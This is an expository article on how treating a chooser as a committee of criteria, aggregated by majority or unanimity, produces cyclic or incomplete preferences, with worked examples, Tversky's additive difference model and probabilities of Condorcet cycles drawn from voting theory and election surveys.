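# Committee aggregation as a source of intransitive and incomplete preferences

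## Preferences, criteria and inner committees

In decision theory, a committee model treats a single chooser, such as a person, firm or machine, as a group of voters. The voters are the chooser's criteria. A criterion is anything inside the chooser that ranks the options, such as an attribute like price, a motive, an inner voice, or a part of a program (a "subagent") with goals of its own. Each criterion has its own ranking, and a fixed rule computes the chooser's preferences from these rankings.

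A rule that combines several rankings can produce preferences that lack properties all of those rankings had. If the rule follows the majority of the criteria, the chooser's preferences can run in a circle. If it requires the criteria to be unanimous, it can leave some pairs of options unranked. Utility theory, which gives each option a number and assumes that people choose the option with the highest number, allows neither result. So it matters whether real choosers work like committees, which rule they use, and whether they are worse off for it.

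### Preference, indifference and gaps

A preference is a comparison from somebody's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises it as a subjective comparative evaluation, which separates it both from a judgement about one item alone ("x is good") and from the claim that x is simply better than y, whoever is choosing. Logicians usually start from one relation, weak preference, which reads "at least as good as", and define the rest from it:

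- The chooser strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y in her eyes and y is not at least as good as x.
- She is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other.
- She has a gap if neither is at least as good as the other.

A chooser with no gaps has complete preferences; one with a gap anywhere has incomplete preferences. ("Prefers" on its own means strict preference.)

Some gaps in a chooser's preferences exist only because she hasn't thought long enough to find the ranking she already has. In other cases she could settle the comparison in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. The gaps that are hardest to close occur when the options have different advantages that she cannot compare on a common scale. The encyclopedia's example is the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Conflict between criteria can produce this third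 kind of gap.

To an observer, a gap in someone's preferences looks a lot like indifference, since in both cases she might take whichever option is nearer. The standard way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. If she is indifferent between x and y, she should prefer a slightly better x to y. If there is a gap, the improvement need not make her prefer x. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) traces the idea to a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954.

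In a well-known example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, someone compares a career as a corporate lawyer with a career as a philosopher and finds neither better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If she had been indifferent between the original two, the raise should have made the legal career better than the philosophical one. So, on this argument, she was not indifferent, and since she had no preference either way, her preferences have a gap.

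### Transitivity, and what the test assumes

Preferences are transitive if, whenever the chooser prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. The small-improvement test requires a slightly stronger condition: if she prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z, she prefers x to z. Transitivity of weak preference, the usual textbook axiom, guarantees both.

Without that assumption the test shows nothing about gaps, as Raleigh argues in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. One can run the reasoning backwards. Start by assuming that preferences are complete. The would-be lawyer prefers neither original career, so she must be indifferent. She prefers the improved legal career to the original one but not to the philosophical one. It follows that her preference has failed to carry across indifference, and the same three answers now count against transitivity and leave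 completeness alone. (A third response, which Raleigh attributes to the philosopher Donald Regan, is that a fully rational person would never be sure of all three answers in the first place.)

This matters because indifference is not always transitive. The encyclopedia describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the last. Neighbouring cups taste the same, although the drinker clearly prefers the first to the last. Suppose she notices only differences of ten grains or more. A cup with 20 grains then tastes the same to her as a cup with 15. If the 20 grains are cut to 10, she prefers the new cup to the original, but it still tastes the same as the cup with 15. The test would count her preferences as incomplete, when she simply can't taste small differences. A larger improvement avoids this mistake, since she prefers a cup with no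 sugar to the one with 15 grains. The test is therefore more convincing when x can improve by several times the smallest noticeable amount and still not be preferred to y.

There is some evidence that ordinary people break transitivity in this way. Raleigh cites a 2016 study in which Messerli and Reuter gave subjects hard cases of the lawyer-and-philosopher type, and he reads the results as suggesting that a significant majority would violate transitivity.

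Acyclicity is a weaker requirement than transitivity. Preferences are acyclic if there is no series of options in which the chooser prefers each to the next and the last to the first. Somebody who prefers x to y and y to z but has a gap between x and z has acyclic preferences that are not transitive. Van Hees and colleagues prove that the answers which trigger the test always fit some complete and acyclic ranking, so anyone who requires only acyclicity can accept all of Chang's answers and deny that there is a gap.

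### One profile, three rules

The simplest case in which the result depends entirely on the aggregation rule has three options and three criteria. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* gives an example in which somebody compares three universities, x, y and z, by research output, teaching output and external impact. From best to worst, the ranking is xyz on research, yzx on teaching and zxy on impact. Each ranking is the previous one with the top option moved to the bottom, so the set is called a rotated profile.

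| Comparison | Research | Teaching | Impact | Majority rule | Unanimity rule | One criterion drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | y | x | x | no preference | x in 2/3 of choices |
| y against z | y | y | z | y | no preference | y in 2/3 of choices |
| z against x | x | z | z | z | no preference | z in 2/3 of choices |

Under majority rule, the chooser prefers x to y if more criteria favour x than favour y. Suppose x, y and z are universities, and two of three criteria rank x above y, two rank y above z, and two rank z above x. The chooser's preferences then form a cycle, so whichever university the chooser picks, they prefer another.

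Under the stricter unanimity rule, the chooser prefers x to y only if no criterion ranks x below y and at least one ranks it above. In the rotated profile, the criteria disagree about every pair, so the rule yields no preference between any two options. The small-improvement test confirms that these are gaps in the chooser's preferences rather than indifference. If x improves slightly on all three criteria, but not enough to overtake y or z on any of them, the chooser prefers the improved x to the old one. But y still ranks higher on teaching, so the chooser does not prefer the improved x to y.

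Ordinary criteria can produce such profiles. In *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, Gaertner (2018) imagines an engineer comparing four designs of increasing power. The order is a, b, c, d by weight; c, b, d, a by ratio of power to weight; and d, a, b, c by cost. Removing c leaves abd, bda and dab, which is the rotated profile again.

Unanimity keeps the chooser out of cycles if each criterion is transitive, ties included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. All other comparisons between balls of the same colour are ties. So box 1 beats box 2, box 2 beats box 3, and box 3 beats box 1, each with one colour in favour and none against. This is enough for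 both majority and unanimity, so both rules produce a cycle. The cycle is possible because ties within each criterion are not transitive. For example, the red ball in box 1 beats the one in box 2, yet both tie with the one in box 3. The usual committee model excludes this by requiring a proper ordering from each criterion.

### Why repeated choices are hard to read

Each time a choice comes up, the chooser in the last column of the table draws one of the three criteria at random, with equal chances, and lets that criterion decide instead of taking a vote. Over many choices, it picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. Anyone who saw only those totals would probably conclude that its preferences form a cycle.

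*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) uses a story to show that cyclic choices can come from transitive preferences. A doctoral student meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places: the alumni centre, the business library and the coffee shop. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. The student begins to doubt her rationality. She explains that she always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, and that she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her ranking on each day is transitive because it follows distance, and the three daily rankings together form a rotated profile.

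The student was relying on weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then she chooses x over z at least half the time. The adviser violates it, since she chooses x over z only a third of the time. But checking the condition amounts to taking a majority vote among her separate choices, and majority votes can produce cycles from transitive rankings, a result known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. The cycle may therefore come entirely from how her choices are counted, even if her ranking is transitive each time she chooses.

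There is a better condition. Write p(x,y) for the share of choices in which x wins against y, and suppose that every choice comes from some transitive ranking, possibly a different one each time, with a mixture of rankings that does not depend on which pair is on offer. The current ranking fails to have x above y in a share 1 - p(x,y) of cases, and fails to have y above z in a share 1 - p(y,z). Both must therefore hold in a share of at least p(x,y) + p(y,z) - 1, and whenever both hold, x is above z as well. So p(x,z) is at least that large, which rearranges to the triangle inequality:

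p(x,y) + p(y,z) - p(x,z) ≤ 1

The adviser just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 - 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second adviser, who takes the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the first over the third 70% of the time. He fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 - 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce his choices, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and look steadier than hers. For a mixture to produce them, he would have to take the first place over the third at least 80% of the time.

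For a chooser who picks x over y, y over z and z over x with the same probability q, the inequality becomes 2q - (1 - q) ≤ 1, or q ≤ 2/3. The random-criterion chooser has q = 2/3. A majority committee with the same three criteria would make these choices every time, so its q would be 1, and it would stay above 2/3 if it erred at random in less than a third of its choices. With enough data, a violation of the inequality can therefore distinguish a real majority cycle from a shifting but transitive ranking. Satisfying the inequality does not rule out a majority committee, because one that errs often enough satisfies it too.

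Gaps are harder to detect than cycles because most experiments on transitivity make people choose one of two options, without allowing "neither" or "no preference" as an answer. A unanimity committee with the rotated profile therefore has to break its deadlock. If it tosses a fair coin, every choice rate will be near one half, both conditions will hold, and the record will not show the gaps. If it draws a criterion at random, its record will look just like the adviser's. Coin-tossing can also produce false cycles. Three comparisons have eight possible patterns of winners, two of which are cycles, so someone who tosses a coin once for each pair will appear to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that tests of weak stochastic transitivity on small samples can have extremely high false-alarm rates when choice rates are near one half.

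### Two rival predictions

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, the mathematician Kenneth May (1954) used the committee model to criticize utility theory. He argued from both theory and experiment that we should expect circular preferences when people choose by numerous criteria, and that utility theory therefore cannot describe many people's economic preferences even approximately.

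Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause discussed the divided individual in a 1986 chapter, "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker". The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine several rankings of three or more options into one. No such rule can accept every possible set of rankings, always return a complete and transitive ranking, respect unanimity, compare two options only by how the voters rank those two, and still avoid making one voter a dictator. According to Vienneau's *Faustian Agents* (2010), Krause later used the term "character" for the rule by which a divided agent chooses among its inner rankings. Gaertner reports that Samir Okasha applied the theorem to the philosophy of science, treating Thomas Kuhn's criteria for judging scientific theories (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) as five voters inside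 one scientist.

John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment theory, used the model in 2019 to argue that an agent nobody can exploit may behave like a committee in which every member has a veto. A later post, *Why Not Subagents*, revises this view.

The majority reading that descends from May and the veto reading in Wentworth's argument make different predictions about a chooser with conflicting criteria. Suppose the criteria form a rotated profile. If the chooser decides by majority, it has a definite preference on every pair and, apart from slips, keeps that preference when the pair comes up again. Its choices form a cycle, at rates that no mixture of transitive rankings can match. It may also be open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. If it decides by unanimity, it keeps the option it already has, even if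 the alternative is improved slightly, and the trades it accepts show no cycle. An experimenter testing the unanimity prediction has to let the chooser decline, because the unanimity rule doesn't determine what it does when it must pick.

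## How majority comparison across criteria produces cycles

May's argument starts from the requirement that a utility function give x a higher number than y if a person prefers x to y. If she prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, the function would need u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x), which would make u(x) greater than itself. No utility function can describe her preferences, so an experiment that looks for cycles also tests whether utility theory applies to her.

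The rest of the argument comes from voting theory. According to Moscati's *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004), May became interested in majority decisions in the late 1940s and was one of the first to review Arrow's 1951 book on collective choice. The Condorcet paradox requires only three transitive rankings and a majority count, and the count is the same whether the rankings belong to three people or to one. May therefore replaced the voters with one person's conflicting criteria.

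In the rotated profile of the three universities, a different pair of criteria supports each of the chooser's preferences, so majority counting need not produce a single consistent order. No criterion can belong to all three majorities, because its own ranking would then be cyclic. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) gives the same example with three human voters.

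May thought this mattered for economics because consumers choose between bundles of different goods, which they may well rank by conflicting criteria. He believed economists should ask "under what conditions does transitivity fail" instead of whether preferences are transitive. His argument gives one such condition, but it is theoretical and so provides no estimate of how many people count criteria in this way.

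### Counting criteria and adding scores

A majority count gives each criterion one vote for the better option, however large the difference. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, note that the count also ignores how many other options lie between the two. In the rotated profile, x is one place above y on research and on impact, but two places below it on teaching. Adding up the places would make x and y level, and would give the same result for the other two pairs.

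Scores make the loss of information easier to see. Suppose that the three universities have these marks out of ten:

| University | Research | Teaching | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| y | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 |
| z | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |

The rankings are the same as before (xyz, yzx and zxy), so majority rule still produces the cycle. The totals rank y first, x second and z third. The two methods disagree about two of the three pairs:

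| Comparison | Research | Teaching | Impact | Majority rule | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | +1 | -6 | +1 | x, by 2 to 1 | y, by 4 points |
| y against z | +4 | +4 | -2 | y, by 2 to 1 | y, by 6 points |
| z against x | -5 | +2 | +1 | z, by 2 to 1 | x, by 2 points |

Under majority rule, x beats y because of two leads of a single point each, although y is six points ahead on teaching.

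Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a formula that connects the two methods, the additive difference model. (H. W. Morrison had proposed essentially the same model in 1962.) Let u_i(x) be the score of option x on criterion i. The chooser takes the difference between the scores of x and y on each criterion and applies a function f_i, which determines how much a difference of that size counts. She then adds the results and prefers x to y if

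f_1(u_1(x) - u_1(y)) + f_2(u_2(x) - u_2(y)) + ... + f_n(u_n(x) - u_n(y)) > 0

Each function f_i increases with the difference, and a lead for x counts as much as the same lead for y, so f_i(-d) = -f_i(d).

If every f_i is linear, meaning that it multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the chooser prefers x to y when x has the higher weighted total. An option's total does not depend on what she compares it with, so no cycle can occur.

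Majority rule results if f_i returns only the sign of the difference: +1 for a lead, -1 for a deficit and 0 for a tie. The sum is then the number of criteria that favour x minus the number that favour y. This is a limiting case, because Tversky requires functions that increase continuously, while the sign function jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else. But with three criteria and no ties, the votes for and against differ by at least one, so a continuous increasing function close enough to the sign function gives the same verdict on every pair and therefore the same cycle.

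On any single criterion, this model ranks the options from highest score to lowest. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2004), in *‘Additive difference’ models without additivity and subtractivity*, consider this an advantage over more permissive models because they expect intransitivity mainly when a chooser combines information from several criteria. Their own models keep the ranking on each criterion but replace addition and subtraction with weaker conditions, and they still allow cycles.

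### Why three criteria require linear functions

Tversky proved exactly when the additive difference model is transitive. With one criterion, it always is. With two, it is transitive if and only if the two criteria's difference functions have the same shape, apart from a change of unit. With three or more, every difference function has to be linear.

The reason is easiest to see when all the criteria share one function f. (Tversky first shows that transitivity forces them to, again up to a change of unit, by considering options that differ on only two criteria at a time.) Take three options x, y and z:

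- x leads y by s on the first criterion and by t on the second, and trails by r on the third. Choose r so that it exactly offsets the two leads, which means f(r) = f(s) + f(t). The chooser is indifferent between x and y.
- y leads z by t on the first criterion, trails it by t on the second and ties with it on the third. The chooser is indifferent again.
- x therefore leads z by s + t on the first criterion, ties on the second and trails by r on the third.

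If her preferences are transitive, she must also be indifferent between x and z, so f(s + t) = f(r) = f(s) + f(t). This must hold for every s and t within the range of the scores. The only increasing functions that satisfy it are straight lines through zero.

Cycles do not arise when there are only two criteria and both have the same f, whatever its shape. Only an equal deficit on one criterion can then offset a lead on the other. If the leads and deficits match in each of two comparisons, their totals across both also match.

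The theorem shows that cycles can also arise when the size of differences is taken into account. Suppose f is the square root, so that a lead four times as large counts twice as much. Consider three options with scores of (2.1, 2.1, 0), (1, 1, 4) and (0, 1.9, 4). The first beats the second by about 0.10, the second beats the third by about 0.05, and the third beats the first by about 0.10. This chooser uses all the information about every difference, and large advantages can compensate for small disadvantages. Tversky stresses this possibility because most earlier explanations of intransitive choice assumed that people ignore some of the information.

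Curved functions are also psychologically ordinary. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe someone to whom the gap between a $50,000 job and a $60,000 job seems smaller than the sum of the two $5,000 steps between them. For that person, f(s + t) is less than f(s) + f(t).

They go too far, however, when they write that the non-linear model guarantees intransitivity. With two criteria, the model need not produce it. With three or more, the theorem implies only that transitivity fails somewhere among all the options the model covers, so preferences over a particular set of options may still be transitive. If the chooser applies the square root to the university scores in the table, she prefers y to z, z to x and y to x, which is not a cycle, although the totals rank x above z. As Tversky says, an experimenter who doesn't know the shape of the functions may find it very hard to identify options that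 would reveal the failure.

### The need for a common scale

A weighted sum prevents cycles, but it requires information that the rankings do not contain. The chooser has to know how many points of research one point of teaching is worth, and that rate has to be the same along the whole scale.

Different weights lead to different winners. If the three criteria count equally, y comes first with 21 points. If research counts six times as much as each of the others, x comes first, with 57 points to y's 56. If impact counts five times as much as each of the others, z comes first with 43 points, against 41 for both x and y. The rankings on each criterion are the same in all these cases, and so is the majority cycle. So the sum gives a consistent order only because somebody has already decided how to weight the criteria.

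Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a novice who wants to buy a computer and consults several consumer guides, each of which ranks the models. She has no basis for judging how much better one model is than another, so she could defend following the majority of the guides. This rule becomes more tempting as the majority grows. If one option ranked higher on eleven of twelve equally important dimensions, most people would probably call it better. But even a rule that requires eleven out of twelve can produce a cycle when there are twelve or more options.

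Even people who could work out the trade-offs may prefer to compare one criterion at a time. Tversky points out that it is much easier to judge the difference in intelligence between two job candidates than the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. Comparing criterion by criterion also lets people cancel differences that are roughly equal. A house buyer may decide that differences in style and location balance out, and then only have to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

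How the options are presented may matter too. Tversky suggests that voters are more likely to form an overall value for each candidate if the candidates appear separately and each covers all the issues. They are more likely to compare candidates issue by issue if the campaign takes one issue at a time and every candidate responds to it. He reports no experiment on this. Comparing by criterion does not produce cycles by itself, since a chooser whose functions are linear gets the same answer either way.

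Majority rule has a weaker justification when one person applies it to criteria than when a group applies it to votes. Citizens may have a moral claim to an equal vote, but a criterion such as research output does not. Bar-Hillel and Margalit attribute the use of majority rule in groups to ethical or political considerations, and its use by a single chooser to convenience and simplicity. People can trade one attribute against another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice that they are in a cycle they want to leave.

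But this solution works only if the trade-offs reflect what the chooser cares about. Bar-Hillel and Margalit warn that valuing each option separately can hide a real cycle, just as comparing differences can distort a real ranking. If the novice invented a weight for each guide, her ranking would be consistent, but its consistency would not be evidence that she had found the best computer.

### Limits of the argument

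Two equally weighted criteria cannot produce a majority cycle. If they disagree about a pair, the vote is one to one and the chooser has no preference. With two criteria, majority rule is therefore the same as the unanimity rule, which never produces a cycle when each criterion orders the options properly.

The ties are less tidy. Suppose one criterion ranks the options xyz and the other ranks them zxy. Both put x above y, but they split over z against x and over z against y. The chooser therefore has no preference between x and z or between z and y, although she prefers x to y. A slight improvement to x that leaves both rankings unchanged wouldn't break its tie with z, so by the small-improvement test these ties look like gaps. (Two criteria can produce a real cycle under other rules, for instance if the chooser ignores small differences on one criterion but not on the other.)

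Unequal weights can also remove the cycle. If one criterion has more than half of the total weight and ranks all the options without ties, it decides every comparison, and the chooser's preferences match its ranking. If each of three criteria has less than half of the weight, any two still outvote the third, so even weights of 49, 49 and 2 produce the same cycle in the rotated profile as equal weights. In a weighted sum, a criterion with a weight of 2 would hardly matter unless the differences on it were very large.

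Not every conflict between criteria leads to a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which treats the performance metrics for machine-learning models as voters, relies on Duncan Black's 1948 result that pairwise majority is transitive for an odd number of single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line so that each ranking falls steadily on both sides of its favourite. With three options, the middle one on the line can then never be ranked last. The rotated profile fails this condition because each option comes last once.

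May's argument also assumes that the chooser compares options in pairs. Moscati reports that the subjects in May's experiment never saw all three options at once. Someone who sees all three universities together can't choose by pairwise majority, because each university loses to another, so she has to choose in some other way. She might add the scores and choose y. If she has only the rankings, she may as well draw lots, because each university has one first place, one second and one third. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that people sometimes like majority comparison because it gives them a reason to choose between options that are otherwise equivalent.

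A majority chooser who meets options one after another may never notice the cycle. Suppose she compares x with z and takes z, then compares z with y and takes y. As Tversky observes of such sequences, she may never compare y with x, the option she discarded first. If she did, she would prefer x. The result depends on the order, so anyone who controls the order can make any of the three options win by introducing it last, after the one option that beats it has been eliminated.

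Bar-Hillel and Margalit end by asking whether preferences are ever cyclic. Perhaps people have a transitive ranking and use comparative rules as an easy approximation to it, which reverses only options that are nearly equivalent. They admit that they cannot find out someone's preferences independently of her choices. This defence is also weaker for majority rule than for a rule that ignores small differences. In the university example, majority rule puts x above y although y's total is four points higher. If teaching scores had no upper limit, y's lead on teaching could be any size and x would still win by two votes to one.

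## How likely majority cycles are when criteria agree or conflict

May's argument shows that majority comparison can produce cycles, but not how often. The frequency depends on how the criteria's rankings are related. With three criteria, cycles are rare when the criteria mostly agree and certain when they conflict as much as possible.

### Independent criteria

The simplest assumption is that the criteria are independent. Suppose each of three criteria ranks three options without ties, with all six possible rankings equally likely. This gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles.

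A cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x needs at least two of the three criteria to support each preference, which makes at least six votes in total. A transitive ranking can support at most two of these preferences, so each criterion must support exactly two, and only the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy do so. All three rankings must appear, because if two criteria shared a ranking, one preference would have at most one vote. The three rankings can be assigned to the three criteria in six ways, and the reverse cycle can arise in another six, so 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6%, are cyclic.

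If a coin toss decided each pair among three options, the results would form a cycle 25% of the time. Harrison-Trainor (2020) explains in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* that voting produces fewer cycles because each voter ranks all the options, so an option that beats one rival is more likely to beat the other.

More criteria make cycles somewhat more likely. Embar and Zeilberger, in *Counting Condorcet*, find 540 cyclic profiles for five voters, which is 6.9% of the total. As the number of voters grows, the share approaches a limit that Guilbaud published in 1952:

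1/4 - (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

More options make a much larger difference. Harrison-Trainor collects the probabilities that some option beats every other by majority. Subtracting them from one gives the chance that no option does:

| Options | 3 criteria | 15 criteria | Limit for many criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 16.4% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 23.5% | 25.1% |
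| 6 | 20.2% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 34.6% | 36.9% |

With four or more options, cycles are more common than these figures suggest, because three options can form a cycle even when a fourth beats them all. A majority winner becomes rare as the number of options grows. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences* (2025) cites a result by Robert May (not the Kenneth May of the committee model) that with three voters, the chance of a winner shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of options. Quadrupling the number of options therefore roughly halves that chance.

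A second model treats every tally, rather than every profile, as equally likely. A tally records how many criteria have each ranking, but not which criteria they are. Gehrlein and Fishburn (1976) studied this model in *Condorcet's paradox and anonymous preference profiles*. Three criteria have 56 possible tallies, of which two, or 3.6%, are cyclic. Embar and Zeilberger give a short proof that the share approaches 1/16, or 6.25%, as the number of criteria grows. These figures are lower than the first model's because the second model gives extra weight to agreement. Three identical rankings and the rotated profile each count as one tally, although the first can arise in only one way and the second in six.

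Neither model comes from data about real rankings. Gehrlein and Lepelley acknowledge in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* that empirically minded researchers often criticise such assumptions. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (2022) proves that other distributions can make a majority winner much less likely than complete randomness does. Some authors had suggested that complete randomness was the worst case.

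### Criteria that agree

Real criteria are often correlated. A well-run university, for example, may do well on research, teaching and impact. To represent this, suppose each criterion follows a common ranking with probability q and otherwise follows one drawn with equal probability from all six possible rankings. Each of the five other rankings then has probability b = (1 - q)/6, and the common ranking has probability a = q + b.

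One of the two kinds of cycle uses the common ranking and two others, so its probability is 6ab². The other kind uses three of the other rankings and has probability 6b³. Together they give

6b²(a + b) = (1 - 3q² + 2q³)/18

The expected rank correlation between two criteria, on a scale from -1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, is q². Both criteria follow the common ranking with probability q², and their correlation is then 1. In all other cases at least one of them is random, and the expected correlation is zero. The same kind of count for five criteria gives the fourth column:

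| q | Expected correlation | Cycles, 3 criteria | Cycles, 5 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Slight agreement among criteria barely reduces the rate of majority cycles, but a correlation of 0.25 is enough to halve it for three criteria. Moving from three criteria to five makes cycles slightly more common when q is 0.5 and less common when it is 0.8. With enough criteria, though, any q above zero makes cycles extremely rare, because the random rankings tend to cancel out and the common ranking decides every pair.

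These results don't depend much on the assumption that a criterion either copies the common ranking exactly or ignores it. In the Mallows model, a ranking is less likely the more swaps of neighbouring options it takes to reach it from the common one. If each swap halves the probability, the expected correlation between two criteria is 0.18 and three criteria form a cycle 3.1% of the time. The copying model gives 3.4% at the same correlation. The two models also agree when there are many criteria. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) notes that under the Mallows model, the probability that the favoured option is the majority winner tends to one as the number of voters (here, criteria) grows.

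### Criteria that conflict

In a three-criterion cycle, every pair of options splits the criteria two to one. If all three criteria rank x above y, then x dominates y and no cycle is possible. Among the 216 random profiles, 114 contain at least one dominated option. Removing them leaves 102 profiles, of which 12 are cyclic, so the cycle rate doubles from 5.6% to 11.8% even though the rankings were random to begin with.

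Experimenters often deliberately exclude profiles with a dominated option. A choice between two flats is not very informative if one is cheaper, larger and closer to work, so a researcher is likely to build a menu in which each flat has some advantage over each of the others. This makes a majority cycle more likely before anyone has made a choice. The proportional increase is largest when the criteria usually agree, because most profiles then contain a dominated option. In the copying model, excluding these profiles raises the rate of cycles from 2.8% to 9.3% when q is 0.5, and from 0.6% to 5.1% when q is 0.8.

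A researcher may go further and try to make the options equally attractive overall by keeping only the menus where each option's ranks on the three criteria add up to the same total. Each option must then come first once, second once and third once, and only the 12 cyclic profiles meet this requirement. Every menu she keeps will therefore produce a cycle in someone who compares by majority. These 12 profiles are also the only ones with an average correlation of -1/2 between criteria, the lowest possible for three rankings.

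The same thing happens in large electorates. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves that when rankings are random and every pairwise vote is almost tied, a majority winner is much less likely than usual. With three options, the chance of a cycle approaches one in four, the same as if a coin flip decided each pair.

Conflict also reverses the effect of adding criteria. Suppose each criterion picks at random from only three rankings, xyz, yzx and zxy. Embar and Zeilberger's counts for this case imply a cycle in 22% of profiles with three criteria, 37% with five, 57% with nine and 86% with 23. The percentage tends to 100% because two thirds of the criteria support each preference in the cycle on average, and adding criteria makes the actual support more likely to be close to that average.

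*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) considers an adversary who assigns each voter a distribution over rankings, chosen from a fixed set, and tries to produce a majority cycle. It proves that if the average majority preferences contain no cycle under any mixture of these distributions, even counting ties as links, the adversary's chance of success falls exponentially as voters are added. If some mixture does produce such a cycle, the adversary can keep that chance from approaching zero.

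### Single-peaked rankings and value restriction

Some patterns of agreement rule out majority cycles. The best known is Black's single-peakedness, under which no criterion ranks the middle of three options last. Someone choosing between a small, a medium and a large car might have one criterion that favours the small car (parking), one that favours the large car (luggage space) and several that favour the medium car. These criteria rank different cars first, but none ranks the medium car last.

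Since no criterion ranks medium last, any criterion that ranks small above medium must also rank medium above large. So if a majority of the criteria prefer small to medium, that same majority prefers small to large, and small beats large as well. By the same reasoning, if a majority prefer large to medium, large also beats small, so neither cycle can occur.

Amartya Sen's condition of value restriction is more general. It requires that at least one of the three options is either never first, never in the middle or never last in any ranking (Hou 2022, *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework*). This rules out cycles for an odd number of criteria without ties. Embar and Zeilberger's construction implies that every cyclic profile contains xyz, yzx and zxy, or the three reverse rankings, at least once each. In either case, every option takes every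 position, so the condition fails.

Ken-ichi Inada added further conditions, one of which covers pass-or-fail criteria. If every criterion sorts the options into at most two grades, no majority cycle is possible. The option that passes more criteria wins each comparison, so majority voting ranks the options by their number of passes.

These conditions are sufficient to prevent cycles, but not necessary. With three criteria that rank the options at random, 78% of profiles are single-peaked for some arrangement of the options, and 94% contain no cycle. With 15 criteria, fewer than 1% are single-peaked, yet 92% still contain no cycle. A single criterion with an unusual ranking is enough to violate single-peakedness, but it usually doesn't change a majority.

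Gehrlein and Lepelley's *Elections, Voting Rules and Paradoxical Outcomes* studies several measures of how close a profile comes to meeting a condition, under the name "group mutual coherence". A simple one counts how many criteria rank each option last and takes the smallest count. If that count is zero, the profile is single-peaked and cannot be cyclic. If it is one, 25% of random profiles with three criteria are cyclic, and 11% of those with five.

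Adding a criterion doesn't necessarily make a cyclic majority ranking transitive. Hou proves that the rotated profile needs at least two more rankings to produce a transitive majority ranking. One more vote for x over z only ties that comparison at two votes each. Two added rankings are enough if both are xyz.

### How often elections produce cycles

Elections provide the best evidence on how real rankings combine, although voters are people, not criteria. Cycles sometimes occur in large groups. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate*, found one in a poll that asked Danish voters whom they preferred as prime minister.

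Majority cycles seem to be very rare, however. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, report that a 2014 review of the evidence had left the question open, largely because good data were scarce. They examined surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair of parties or candidates by majority. A cycle left only one election without a majority winner, the 2011 presidential election in Peru, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. Across all the elections, 5 of 8,099 sets of three options formed a cycle, or 0.06%. If people had ranked the options independently and at random, there would have been more than a hundred times as many cycles.

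Barbaro and Kurella attribute this to approximate single-peakedness. Voters tend to like parties less the further the parties are from their own position on the left-right scale, so they seldom rank the middle party last. The strict conditions do not explain the result, because nearly every possible ranking occurs in samples of this size.

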